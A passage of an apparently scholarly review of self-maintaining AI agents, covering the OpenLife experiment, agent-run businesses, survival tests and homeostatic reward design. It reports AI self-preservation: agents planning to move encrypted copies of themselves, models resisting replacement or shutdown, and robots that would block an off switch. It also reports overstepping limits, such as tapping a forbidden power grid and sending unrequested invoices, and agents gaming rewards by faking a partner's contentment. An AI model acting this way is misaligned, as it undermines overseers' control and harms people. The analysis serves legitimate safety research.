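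The agents later extended this into a system for signing records of one another's memories, to confirm that each is still the same agent. They also designed a protocol for moving an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere if the group agrees that its host has died. Masumori and colleagues give no figures on whether the agents made fewer mistakes once they kept trust records. Comparing how the agents handled suspicious emails before and after would help settle that.

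### Unprompted activity

An agent that looks after itself has to act without waiting for a message. Masumori and colleagues classified about 10,500 of the agents' messages on Discord, a chat service. They counted a message as a reaction if somebody had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. Almost all messages were reactions at first, but the spontaneous share rose steeply after late April, and eventually most messages were spontaneous.

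This measure is rough. An answer that takes 20 minutes counts as spontaneous, and so does a message an agent writes because its timer has just woken it. The share of spontaneous messages can also rise because other people and agents write less. After the basic income began on 9 May, the agents wrote fewer messages in total, although most were still spontaneous.

The researchers had also changed the agents' instructions just before the rise. OpenClaw's standard prompt describes the agent as a personal assistant, forbids it to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources, and encourages it to stay silent unless addressed. In late April the researchers replaced this with a description of the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". They also changed the labels "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other" in the transcripts that the agents read. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge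 that the new prompt plausibly caused much of the rise. Removing an instruction to stay quiet could make an agent more active even if it has not developed a need to act.

Even the date of this change is uncertain. In *Week 1*, sami describes rewriting its prompt with a human collaborator on day 5, about four weeks earlier. Perhaps they changed only sami's copy at first. If so, the pooled April data from all six agents cover two sets of instructions, and sami's messages from that month don't show how it behaved under the original prompt.

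### Differences between the agents

The agents developed different interests. Sami wrote essays, uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and liv made animations out of text characters. To measure such differences, Masumori and colleagues converted each agent's output into points in a space where texts with similar content lie close together. They then calculated a silhouette score, which for a single piece of text is

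s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

Here a is the average distance from a text to the same agent's other texts, and b is the average distance from that text to the texts of the closest other agent. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.2. A score near 0 means an agent's texts are no more like one another than like another agent's, and a score near 1 means each agent's texts form a separate cluster.

The average score for text the agents wrote without an incoming message was near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May, and then settled well above its starting level. The score for their Discord conversations stayed near zero because the agents adopted a common style when they talked to one another. Masumori and colleagues point out that the score reflects what the agents are concerned with and does not demonstrate stable personalities.

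The underlying models probably account for some of the difference, but they can't easily explain why it grew. The growth could come from the agents' accumulating notes, because an agent that has written about music reads about music when it next wakes, and so has a reason to write more about it. Sami and uro share a model, as do liv and ne, so scoring each pair separately would show how far agents diverge when the model is the same.

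The agents also took on different social roles. The others addressed sami most often, liv addressed others more than any other agent did, and nyx stayed on the edge of the group. Because nyx was the only agent running on a small local model, its role may reflect its abilities more than its history.

### An experiment that kept changing

The researchers added memory processes, sensors and tools during the run, often at the agents' request. A seventh agent, kei, made many of these changes under human supervision. People also opened accounts and repaired failures, giving the agents help that animals seldom get. When the code-hosting site GitHub banned sami in its first week, collaborators gave it a code server and a computer of its own within hours.

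The agents could also find out what the study was about. Their prompts did not describe the experiment, but the researchers did not hide it, and several agents discussed the research or proposed changes to it. An agent that has read about "living AI" may write about survival because it has learned that survival is the topic.

Masumori and colleagues defend this openness as part of their method. They build something that tries to persist, see what it lacks and then supply it. This is a reasonable way to learn what these agents need, and it uncovered problems that a simulation might have missed, such as websites that require a phone number. But it can't separate the effects of the budget from those of the prompt, the new tools and the helpers. The simplest improvement would be to run copies of the agents with an unlimited budget.

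Reviewers made the same criticism of one of the agents, Sami, when they rejected a paper about its own life that it had submitted to a conference on artificial life. According to samiopenlife, in *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost*, they objected that the agent's energy came from outside, that the paper had no comparison group, and that the agent had analysed its own reports.

The objection about energy applies to OpenLife as a whole. The budget gives the agents an essential variable backed by real costs, since every model call is billed. But the researchers decided what would happen when the budget reached zero, and they changed that rule when the agents got there. Somebody could also restart a stopped agent from its files. The agents therefore have designed needs (grade 3 on the scale of autonomy) and are less precarious than the word "death" suggests. Masumori and colleagues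 do not claim to have created artificial life or full autonomy.

### Solving problems and finding them

Masumori and colleagues conclude from the agents' poverty that a language model that competently solves a problem given to it as a task is much worse at finding and solving the problems that would help it persist.

Sami's record fits this description. In its first week, it submitted three pieces of code to an open-source project in 20 minutes, and the project accepted one. Yet after 170 essays it had made one sale. In samiopenlife's *170 Essays, 1 Sale*, the agent concludes that "staying alive" had come to mean keeping the writing going instead of maintaining whatever paid for it. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the record supports this one, since the agent had a reason to earn money and kept choosing work that didn't pay.

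Whatever problem they chose, the agents also faced online services that require identity documents, phone numbers and proof that the user is human. Masumori and colleagues accept that these requirements account for part of the failure. Agents can do better when their environment gives them something to produce and exchange. In the experiments in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that needed energy to keep operating produced and traded resources without being told to.

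Assigning an agent a problem does not make it much easier to solve, at least when the problem is as broad as making money. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to expand a small phone-app business and brought in no new revenue. Bot detectors blocked it from several marketing sites, and it spent $99.50 on testers whom it encouraged to buy the app. Its computer also froze for three hours because the web browser had used up the memory, and there is no sign in its records that it noticed. Monitoring its own internal state, as living organisms do, would have helped it detect the problem.

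A larger test, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave seven agents $300 each and up to 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing from customers. One reached its limit for outgoing emails and switched to sending strangers invoices for work that nobody had ordered. Almost all the agents chose to sleep most of the time, one for more than 40 hours without a break. Sleeping saves an OpenLife agent money, but these agents did not pay for their own computing, so they gained nothing from sleeping.

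Agents do far better when they have a client and a written brief. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a paid freelance project at least as well as a human professional. Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of 2.5 per cent as a sign that self-funding agents are still some way off. That figure is out of date, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent.

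The contrast that Masumori and colleagues noticed is therefore real, but "assigned" and "self-found" may be the wrong labels for it. Bottleneck Labs assigned the goal and the agents still failed, because they had to decide what to sell, find someone who wanted it and judge from very little feedback whether they were making progress. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tests used different models and three days is a short time to start a business. A better comparison would give the same agent the same opportunities twice, once as a job for somebody else and once as a way to pay its own bills.

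Masumori and colleagues suggest splitting the agent into layers, with an upper layer setting concrete tasks for the capable problem-solver below. Anthropic has tried something similar with an AI shopkeeper, adding a manager agent that could set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. Such a target gives the lower agent work that brings in money, provided the shop already exists. In OpenLife, the upper layer would also have to work out what kind of shop to open, which the present agents fail to do.

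### Servers that pay their own rent

An agent that already has something to sell can manage its money with very simple rules. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, designed a fleet of rented servers that share freely licensed videos and hold their own Bitcoin. They use no language model. Every twelve hours, each server checks its funds:

- If its lease has less than two days left, it sends its remaining Bitcoin to the richest server it can find and lets the lease expire.
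- If the lease has less than 30 days left, it pays for more time.
- If it could set up a new server and still afford about 90 days for itself, it does so and gives the newcomer 40 per cent of its remaining Bitcoin.

The number of days left is an essential variable, and the server acts well before it reaches zero. Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the servers' code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and the rental market. With €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers, and the last one expired on day 153. At €98 a month, the same sum would have kept one server running for more than eight years.

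With simulated income, the fleet fluctuated between about 40 and 80 servers for 510 days. But the researchers set that income at ten times the rent, partly because their replica of the Bitcoin network lost about half of all payments. The experiment shows that the servers can manage money and reproduce, though it did not test whether anyone would pay them.

Each server also inherited a slightly altered level of caution, which determined how much it kept in reserve before reproducing. When income stopped, cautious servers died slightly more often than the others, although Dogariu and Pouwelse had expected them to survive better. When there was income, cautious servers reproduced about a third more slowly.

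Some language-model agents pay for themselves by selling cryptocurrency tokens to speculators. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents issue their own tokens to cover their costs and breed successors. Some of these agents have survived and others have died out. The paper calls the balance of income and spending a "digital metabolism".

Agents can also sell services to other agents, but this market is still tiny. On 2 December 2026, AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* listed 96,056 services with measured use. At list prices, 30 days of that use was worth $74,931, or an average of 78 cents per service. That total would pay OpenLife's basic income for about 167 agents.

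## Testing whether an agent is autonomous and adaptive

The OpenLife agents changed how they worked after losing money, but Masumori and colleagues changed the agents' instructions, tools and funding during the same weeks, so the cause is uncertain. A good test changes one thing at a time and compares the agent with another that differs only in that respect. It can follow five steps:

1. State which grade of goal the agent is supposed to have, and what result would count against the claim.
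2. Disturb the world, the body and the needs in separate trials.
3. Measure how long the agent survives, how much of that time it spends outside its viability zone, and how quickly it recovers.
4. Remove or scramble its internal sensing and see what changes.
5. Rule out simpler explanations.

A tester can check for designed needs (grade 3) by watching whether the agent's choice of goal changes with its internal state. To check for self-produced norms (grade 4), the tester would also delete any rule that ends the run when the agent reaches its limits, and the agent would still have to stop working there.

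### Disturbing one thing at a time

For the robot that has to manage its battery charge and motor temperature, the disturbances might be:

| What changes | Disturbance | Successful response |
|---|---|---|
| World | Move the charger to another room | Searches until it finds the charger |
| Body | Swap the left and right sensors, as in the inverted-vision test | Learns to steer again |
| Needs | Drain the battery from 60 to 30 per cent | Stops exploring and goes to recharge |

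Changing the robot's world or body tests whether it can adapt, while changing its needs tests whether its goals follow from those needs. If the tester drained the battery and moved the charger in the same trial, and the robot ran flat, the tester couldn't tell whether it had ignored its need or had looked for the charger and failed to find it. The changes should also be new to the robot, because a robot that trained with moving chargers may only be repeating a routine.

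The tester should remove an agent's needs as well as create them. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put four copies of a language model in a simulated building for 13 turns, and each copy lost one unit of power per turn. The copies could draw on a shared battery or tap a power grid, which the prompt described as forbidden because it supplied hospitals and homes. When power was scarce, Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped the grid 69 times per 100 agent turns. It still tapped the grid 47 times per 100 when every copy started with enough power to last all 13 turns. In the scarce version alone, all 69 would have looked like attempts to survive.

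### Why survival time is not enough

In an easy world, an agent can survive by doing nothing. Suppose the robot starts at 60 per cent charge, fails at 10 per cent, and uses 1 percentage point per minute when parked and 2 when driving. It lasts 50 minutes if it stays parked, but only 25 if it looks for a charger and doesn't find one. In a 45-minute trial, the parked robot would get a perfect score.

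Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, use a scale that deals with much of this problem. They divide an agent's lifetime by the time it would last if it started with a full store and gathered nothing. If we divide the robot's lifetime by the 50 minutes it lasts when parked, the parked robot scores 1, the unlucky searcher scores 0.5, and a robot that recharges and lasts 200 minutes scores 4. A robot that never leaves its charger would still score well, so the tester also has to move the charger or switch it off.

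Survival time can also measure how little energy an agent uses. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), language models earned energy by answering exam questions and spent it on every token they generated. A model with 9 billion parameters spent 1.5 times as much energy per token as one with 4 billion. In the basic competitive version, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds in every run. Larger models spent more energy than they earned, even when Hansen and colleagues set the same energy use per token for every model, so their higher rate does not fully explain the deficit.

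Long survival does not mean that agents are doing well in other ways. In *TerraLingua*, populations lasted longest, about 2,250 steps on average, when agents could not read the texts that others had left in the world. These agents were also the most aggressive. Populations whose prompt encouraged creativity produced the most texts per agent but died out after about 108 steps.

A tester therefore needs the other two measures as well. The share of time outside the viability zone is

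(steps with any variable outside its limits) / (steps survived).

If crossing a limit kills the agent at once, this share will be close to zero for every agent, so the tester has to set a narrower pair of limits at which regulation ought to begin. Recovery time runs from the disturbance until every variable is back within its limits and stays there for a set period. Testers should always report it with the number of failures. If six of ten robots find the moved charger in 5 minutes on average and the other four run out of charge, reporting only the 5 minutes would make the group look much more adaptive than it is.

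### Interfering with internal sensing

Cutting off all of an agent's internal readings is a weak test, as it was for the artificial lizard. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test by keeping the total amount of sensing the same and changing where the agent directed it.

Their simulated agent had to find food and water on a 6-by-6 grid. It would die after about five steps without either, so it could not survive by standing still. It had four internal signals, including a dummy that never changed, and each reading had a certain probability of being correct. The four probabilities could add up to at most 2.6. Grimbly and colleagues counted how often the agent survived for 60 steps:

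| Where the agent directed its sensing | Correct readings of the most urgent need | Survival, 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 65 per cent | 16 to 24 per cent |
| To the most urgent need | 90 per cent | 37 to 46 per cent |
| To the least urgent need | 57 per cent | 11 to 18 per cent |

These figures come from 11 layouts, with 32 runs of 100 trials on each. Even a planner with an exact model of the world survived about 66 per cent of the time. The agent that acted on its most urgent need also kept some of its advantage when the grid changed during a run.

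Grimbly and colleagues then tried a simpler rule that always favoured the hunger signal. On easy layouts, survival was 83 per cent both with this rule and with following the most urgent need, so survival on those layouts is not evidence that an agent tracks its changing needs. When hunger and thirst took turns as the more urgent need, following the most urgent need beat the fixed rule by 23.5 percentage points.

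A tester can also scramble a sensor by increasing amounts to find out how much accuracy the agent needs. Sowinski and colleagues tested 200 levels of error in the sensor that a simulated forager used to locate food, running 10,000 simulated lives at each level. Small errors in direction made little or no difference, but beyond a threshold the forager's expected lifetime fell sharply. The same procedure would work on a robot's battery gauge.

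The method comes from Kolchinsky and Wolpert's *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018). In one of their models, an agent survived less well because it had accurate information about its surroundings. So an agent that does better with a scrambled sensor may have been using that sensor and been harmed by it. The agent is likely not to have relied on the sensor only if scrambling it changes nothing.

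### Language-model agents on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami looked for survival behaviour in language-model agents that were not told to survive. They based the agents' world on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food. On a 30-by-30 grid, agents used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gained 50 from each energy source, and died when their energy ran out. They could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules but set no goal. The study tested eight models, all since superseded by newer ones.

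Agents that lived alone foraged well with every model, and GPT-4.1 gathered nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps. The agents gathered two to three times as much when the prompt listed objects by coordinates as when it showed a map made of text characters. Their needs were the same in both versions, so the difference reflects how well the models could read the input.

In the scarcity experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. Masumori and Ikegami also ran a version whose prompt included the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared:

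| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked in "game" | Shared in "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both Claude models shared and never attacked. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two attack figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but another passage matches the table.) Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but their figures don't support this well, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

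Survival time would be a particularly bad measure here. An agent that keeps searching for food lasts about 10 steps, one that stays put lasts about 20, and one that immediately kills its neighbour and then stays put lasts about 40.

In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami prompted agents to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, GPT-4o-mini complied in half the trials and every other model complied in all of them. The researchers then put a poison zone in the way and warned the agents that stepping on it would soon kill them. Compliance fell to 33.3 per cent for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and to 83.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

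On average, agents that always complied advanced 13 or 14 squares on the safe route but about 7 through the poison, presumably because they died on the way. An agent that turned back may therefore have correctly judged that it could not deliver the treasure.

A single drive to survive does not seem to explain both results. Such a drive should have led the models that killed for energy to avoid the poison too, but only GPT-4o fits this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but walked into the poison every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away but usually refused to enter the poison.

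### How much six trials can show

Masumori and Ikegami do not state how many trials they ran, but the number can be calculated from their figures. If only one trial out of n contains any sharing, and the agent shares x times in it, the mean is x/n and the standard deviation is x/√n, so the standard deviation divided by the mean is √n. For GPT-4.1-mini in the game version, that is 6.94/2.83, or about 2.45, so n is 6. Two other entries also give 6, and all the percentages match multiples of one sixth.

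GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials without the game sentence and in one of six with it. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the sentence made no difference. There are 924 ways to distribute six attacks over twelve trials. Of these, 36 put five in the first group and one puts all six there, and as many again favour the second group:

p = 2 × (36 + 1) / 924 ≈ 0.08.

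Chance alone would produce such a split about once in 12 attempts. The evidence is weaker still because this was the largest change among eight models, and one of eight comparisons is quite likely to look striking by chance. With six trials per condition, the two counts must differ by at least five for p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between attack rates p₁ and p₂, a tester needs roughly

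n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials per condition. For rates of 50 and 25 per cent, this comes to 55, and Fisher's test, which is stricter, needs about 65.

The evidence for the poison result is stronger when we combine the models. If these percentages also come from six trials each, agents complied in 45 of 48 safe trials and 31 of 48 dangerous ones. If all the trials are independent, p is below 0.001. The warning very probably changed what agents did, but we can't tell why from this calculation.

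### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the grid study with newer models. The most similar study is *TerraLingua*, which used a version of DeepSeek-R1 and included runs whose prompt gave only the physical rules. Conflict, deception and killing were rare in all its conditions. Agents were more aggressive when food was plentiful than in the standard world, where it was scarce, but they also had a longer memory in the plentiful version. In the Energy Society, Hansen and colleagues found that agents rarely chose direct sabotage, but the prompt told agents to stay active, so the study could not test whether they would try to survive without being told to.

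Results from old models may not carry over to new ones. Van Erven and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, repeated a different simulation, in which language models manage a shared resource. Older models benefited greatly from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios, each comparing an installed AI system with a slightly better replacement. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the installed system and once as the replacement. In 61.3 per cent of scenarios, GPT-5.2 favoured whichever system it was playing, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3.5 per cent. When the models judged two systems without playing either, their verdicts were closer to those they gave as the replacement.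 The inconsistency therefore came mainly from models resisting replacement when they played the installed system.

A low score doesn't prove good judgement. In a further test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by almost any rival, including weaker ones. Migliarini and colleagues also stress that their score measures choices, not motives.

### Three explanations and how to separate them

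Masumori and Ikegami believe that language models absorb survival instincts from human writing. If so, a model would favour its own survival however the prompt is worded. But a model might instead be imitating the survival stories in its training text without having any such instinct.

An agent that acts to preserve itself might be responding sensibly to the rules. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems in general, attributing such behaviour to the combination of goal, environment and available actions rather than to an inner will to continue.

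The grid prompt set no goal, but it contained strong hints. Every turn it included the agent's energy and "Age (steps survived)", a space for naming an agent to attack, and a request for the agent's thoughts and feelings. A model could reasonably infer that the number of steps survived was its score. Masumori and Ikegami found that replacing "attack and kill" with milder wording made little difference, but the attack option and the warning about death remained in the prompt.

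They interpret GPT-4o's lower attack rate in the game version, where the stakes were only those of a game, as a sign of real survival instincts. Even if the drop is real, the other explanations fit it too. The extra sentence changes the kind of story a model would imitate and may also change the task the model infers from the prompt.

Three changes to the two-agent experiment would separate the explanations better:

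| Change | If it is a drive | If it is imitation | If it is a sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the same rules without words such as "die", "kill" and "energy" | As many attacks | Far fewer | As many |
| Make killing yield no energy | Far fewer | As many | Far fewer |
| Ask the model to choose for another agent in the same position | Fewer | As many | As many |

A drive to survive and a sensible response to the rules would produce different behavior only in the last row, so the tester should add a version in which the agent's assigned task is to run out of energy quickly. An agent with a drive to survive would delay, while one responding to the rules would use up its energy as assigned. To find out whether attacks depend on need at all, the tester could start some agents with 200 units of energy instead of 20 and give others a false energy reading.

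A model may also behave differently if it realises it is being tested. When Migliarini and colleagues added the sentence "This is an evaluation", the inconsistency of one reasoning model fell from 33 to 20 per cent, though its score without the sentence varied a lot between runs. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, whose behaviour depended on how strongly and clearly the prompt worded an instruction and where the instruction appeared. Each condition therefore needs several phrasings as well as enough trials of each, because more trials alone won't remove the effect of wording.

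## Making self-maintaining agents compatible with people

It is uncertain whether language models have a drive to survive, but an agent that earns reward for staying within its viability zone has one by design. Such an agent can come into conflict with anyone who wants to switch it off or use the resources it needs.

### The off switch

Suppose the robot with two needs has a charge deviation of 4 and is three steps from its charger. A full recharge is then worth about 4.63 in discounted reward. If its owner switches it off on the way and the training run ends there, it receives no further reward. A robot that has learned this will avoid its owner when its battery is low, much as it would avoid a blocked corridor.

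At its setpoints, the robot has no such reason to resist, because it can't gain more than 0 by staying on. But if the training program counts a shutdown as a death, the penalty of 28 that keeps the robot from falling down the stairs also gives it a reason to resist being switched off. A robot that expects a 10 per cent chance of shutdown at the next step has an expected loss of 2.8, so it gains from blocking the switch if it loses less than that by doing so.

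The designer could instead treat shutdown as a pause, but this can make the robot seek shutdown rather than avoid it. If the owner always recharges the robot while it is off, and the reward includes that recharge, the robot earns 6.35 by shutting down and only 4.63 by driving to the charger, so it will learn to press its own switch. To make the robot indifferent to shutdown, the designer would have to credit each shutdown with the reward the robot could have expected if it had stayed on, which is hard to estimate.

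The reward also has no term for effects on others. When its motor is cool, the robot earns 3.83 for reducing its charge deviation from 4 to 2, whether the charger was free or the robot pushed another one out of the way. The amount of charge it seeks at any one time is limited, because charging past the setpoint raises its drive. But its battery will run down again, so a robot that plans ahead may gain from guarding a charger it does not need yet.

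Self-preservation can also serve some other goal. A delivery robot without any needs still has a reason to stay on, because it can't deliver a parcel while it is off. That reason disappears once the parcel arrives or another robot takes over the round. A homeostatic robot still has a reason to stay on after its work is finished or cancelled, because that reason doesn't depend on the work. An owner may be able to make the delivery robot accept shutdown by changing its instructions, but would have to change the homeostatic robot's reward.

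### Adding another agent's needs to the drive

Yoshida and Man studied what makes a homeostatic agent share food. They based their simplest simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh to a neighbour that had none. One agent, the Possessor, controls the food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait.

Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy becomes low with probability 0.1 at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. At each step the Possessor either eats, which makes its own energy high, or passes the food, which makes the Partner's energy high. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row. The Possessor's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, and its reward is the fall in drive.

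Yoshida and Man compared four conditions:

| Condition | Possessor senses the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts |
|---|---|---|
| No link | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes |

Where the Partner's drive counts, the Possessor's drive becomes

D = D_Possessor + 0.5 × D_Partner.

Without this link, eating is always the best choice for the Possessor because it guarantees high energy at the next step. If the Possessor passes the food while its energy is high, it has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low, which adds about 0.29 to its expected drive. If its energy is already low, passing leaves it low. Nothing offsets these losses, even if the Possessor can sense the Partner's hunger, because that hunger has no effect on the reward.

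The Possessor loses no reward even when the Partner dies and the run ends, because a Possessor that keeps eating has a constant drive and earns 0 reward per step. A penalty for the end of the run would have given it a selfish reason to share.

The link changes the calculation. When the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low, eating the food leaves the combined drive at about 1.55, while passing it to the Partner lowers the drive to about 0.37 on average.

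Yoshida and Man trained agents 20 times in each condition, with runs of up to 2,000 steps. Without the link, Possessors rarely passed food and their runs stayed short, even when they could sense the Partner's energy. With the link, both agents survived for a long time. Possessors with affective empathy could not tell when the Partner was hungry, so they passed food often and kept the Partner oversupplied. Those with full empathy were more likely to pass food when the Partner needed it.

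The other two worlds require more work from the helper. In the grid world, the Partner is stuck at one end of a row of five squares and the food is at the other, so the Possessor has to carry it across. In the open field, both agents can move, eat and share. At each step, each agent has a 0.05 per cent chance of an accident that leaves it unable to move until the other brings it food. In both worlds, only agents with linked drives learned to help. In one sequence from the open field, an agent collected food and carried it to its immobilised partner, which could then move again.

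The open-field result is more surprising. Either agent might need rescuing later, so unlinked agents could have gained from exchanging favours, but they did not learn to. A favour benefits a selfish agent only if it makes a return favour more likely, and agents that never help each other cannot discover that.

### Who sets the weight

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, an earlier version of the study, Yoshida and Man (2024) describe the link as a hypothetical term that they added to the reward, so it does not arise from the agents' own needs. They conclude that helping requires some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis.

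They used a weight of 0.5 throughout. The rules of the food-sharing world imply what other weights would do, if the Possessor can sense the Partner's energy and considers only the next step:

| Weight on the Partner's drive | What the Possessor does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Never passes food |
| 0.1 to 1 | Passes food only when its own energy is high and the Partner's is low |
| 1 to 10 | Eats only when its own energy is low and the Partner's is high |
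| Above 10 | Always passes food, and starves |

A weight of 0.5 is well within the range that produces sensible sharing, but that range depends on how fast energy runs down and how much energy helping takes. For a household robot, the manufacturer, the owner and the neighbours may want different weights. Somebody also has to decide whose needs the robot should consider.

The agent itself may have a reason to change the weight. If the Possessor could set it to zero while the Partner was hungry, its combined drive would drop from 1.55 to 0.05, giving it a reward of 1.50. Passing food would give it only about 1.18 on average. As with the battery sensor, the designer has to prevent the agent from changing the weight.

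### Reading and hiding the signs of need

In the experiments so far, the simulation gave the Possessor the Partner's true energy level. A real agent would have to infer it from outward signs. Yoshida and Man therefore gave both agents the same fixed network, which turned an agent's energy level into five visible numbers, a stand-in for a facial expression. The Possessor learned to decode its own energy level from its own expression, then applied the same decoder to the Partner's.

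In the grid world, runs lasted this many steps on average (the ranges cover two ways of presenting the Partner's expression to the Possessor):

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | 342 to 356 | 295 to 368 |
| Affective empathy | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full empathy | 2,625 to 2,812 | 1,125 to 1,182 |

A Partner that starts at its setpoint and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so Possessors with only cognitive empathy probably gave it almost no food. Training the decoder clearly helped with full empathy. With affective empathy alone, the results varied too much between runs to tell whether training helped. Yoshida and Man say further experiments are needed to explain why an untrained decoder worked as well as it did.

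The method assumes that both agents express their needs in the same way. This is reasonable for two monkeys, but a robot cannot learn what a tired person looks like from its own low battery. It would need other evidence, such as what people say about how they feel.

A more serious problem arises if the agent can alter the signs. Suppose the Partner's energy in the grid world is at −0.8. The drive is the squared distance from 0, and the reward is 100 times the reduction in drive. One portion of food raises the Partner's energy to −0.7, which earns the Possessor 0.5 × 100 × (0.64 − 0.49) = 7.5. If the Possessor could instead make the Partner look perfectly content, it would earn 0.5 × 100 × 0.64 = 32 at once, and the Partner would starve. This problem could not appear in the experiments because the Possessor had no action that affected the Partner's expression. A care robot might have many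 such actions, including silencing an alarm or sedating a patient.

The designer could make this harder by measuring the person's condition in a way the robot can't influence, and basing the reward on how the person is doing days later. But even a robot that reads someone's needs correctly may not know what they want. A runner in the last mile of a marathon, for example, is far from several setpoints but does not want a robot to step in.

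### Goals that can be satisfied

A common worry about advanced AI is that it will maximise some quantity without limit. The standard example is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The independent researcher Roland Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that an agent with several needs, each of which it can satisfy, would be safer. Pihlakas suggests a reward of the form

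reward = −Σᵢ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²,

where wᵢ is the importance of objective i. With a target of 100 paperclips and a weight of 1, the 91st paperclip improves the score by 19 and the 100th by 1, while the 101st lowers it by 1. When there are several objectives, the agent usually gains most by working on whichever is furthest from its target, and when all of them are close it can rest. If it does make a harmful mistake, the damage is less likely to spread, because it isn't always looking for more to do.

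Pihlakas also expects such an agent to accept correction. It is designed on the assumption that people may change its setpoints, so it has little reason to plan far ahead or to defend its current ones. One of its objectives can also be to avoid harming its operators.

The formula limits the agent's appetite, but it does not ensure that the agent accepts correction. Suppose the two-need robot is at its charge setpoint of 60 per cent and its owner raises the setpoint to 90. The deviation jumps from 0 to 6 units and the drive from 0 to about 10.9. If the jump is counted as a loss in the reward, the robot loses about 10.9 immediately and earns it back only later, when the reward is discounted, so it learns to prevent such changes. If the jump is left out of the reward, the robot can earn almost 10.9 by charging to the new level, so it learns to provoke them. Pihlakas says the agent should neither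 resist nor induce changes, but that the details still need to be worked out and tested.

A limited target may not limit an agent's effort. An agent with a target of exactly 100 paperclips could keep counting and guarding them for ever to become slightly more certain that it has met the target. Pihlakas recognises a version of this problem, in which an agent devotes enormous resources to proving that it is safe, and recommends diminishing returns for safety checks too. Other open problems include agents that disturb one another's setpoints and useful things, such as money, that have no natural target.

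*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes tests for some of these problems. In one grid world, an agent loses points for having too little or too much food or water but can collect gold without limit, so the gold may outweigh its needs. One proposed remedy is to put those needs first until they are met to a set threshold. In another grid world, the agent earns a cooperation score when it lets a second agent reach the resources.

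### Language models with two needs

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can pursue limited goals for long. They removed the grid, so that the model only read numbers and replied with how much to consume. They ran two models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for 10 trials of 100 steps on each of four tasks:

- Harvest a crop that regrows more slowly when less of it is left.
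- Keep one internal variable near its target despite random changes.
- Keep two such variables near their targets.
- Divide up to 10 units per step between two goals that have no upper limit but give diminishing returns.

Both models largely succeeded with one variable. With the crop, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, while GPT-4o mini let the crop grow to its limit and then took too little. The more striking failures came with two goals:

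| Task and model | Failure began | Result after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two variables, GPT-4o mini | Step 42 | A 5 above its target, B 227 above |
| Two variables, GPT-4o mini | Step 8 | A 3 above its target, B 10,978 above |
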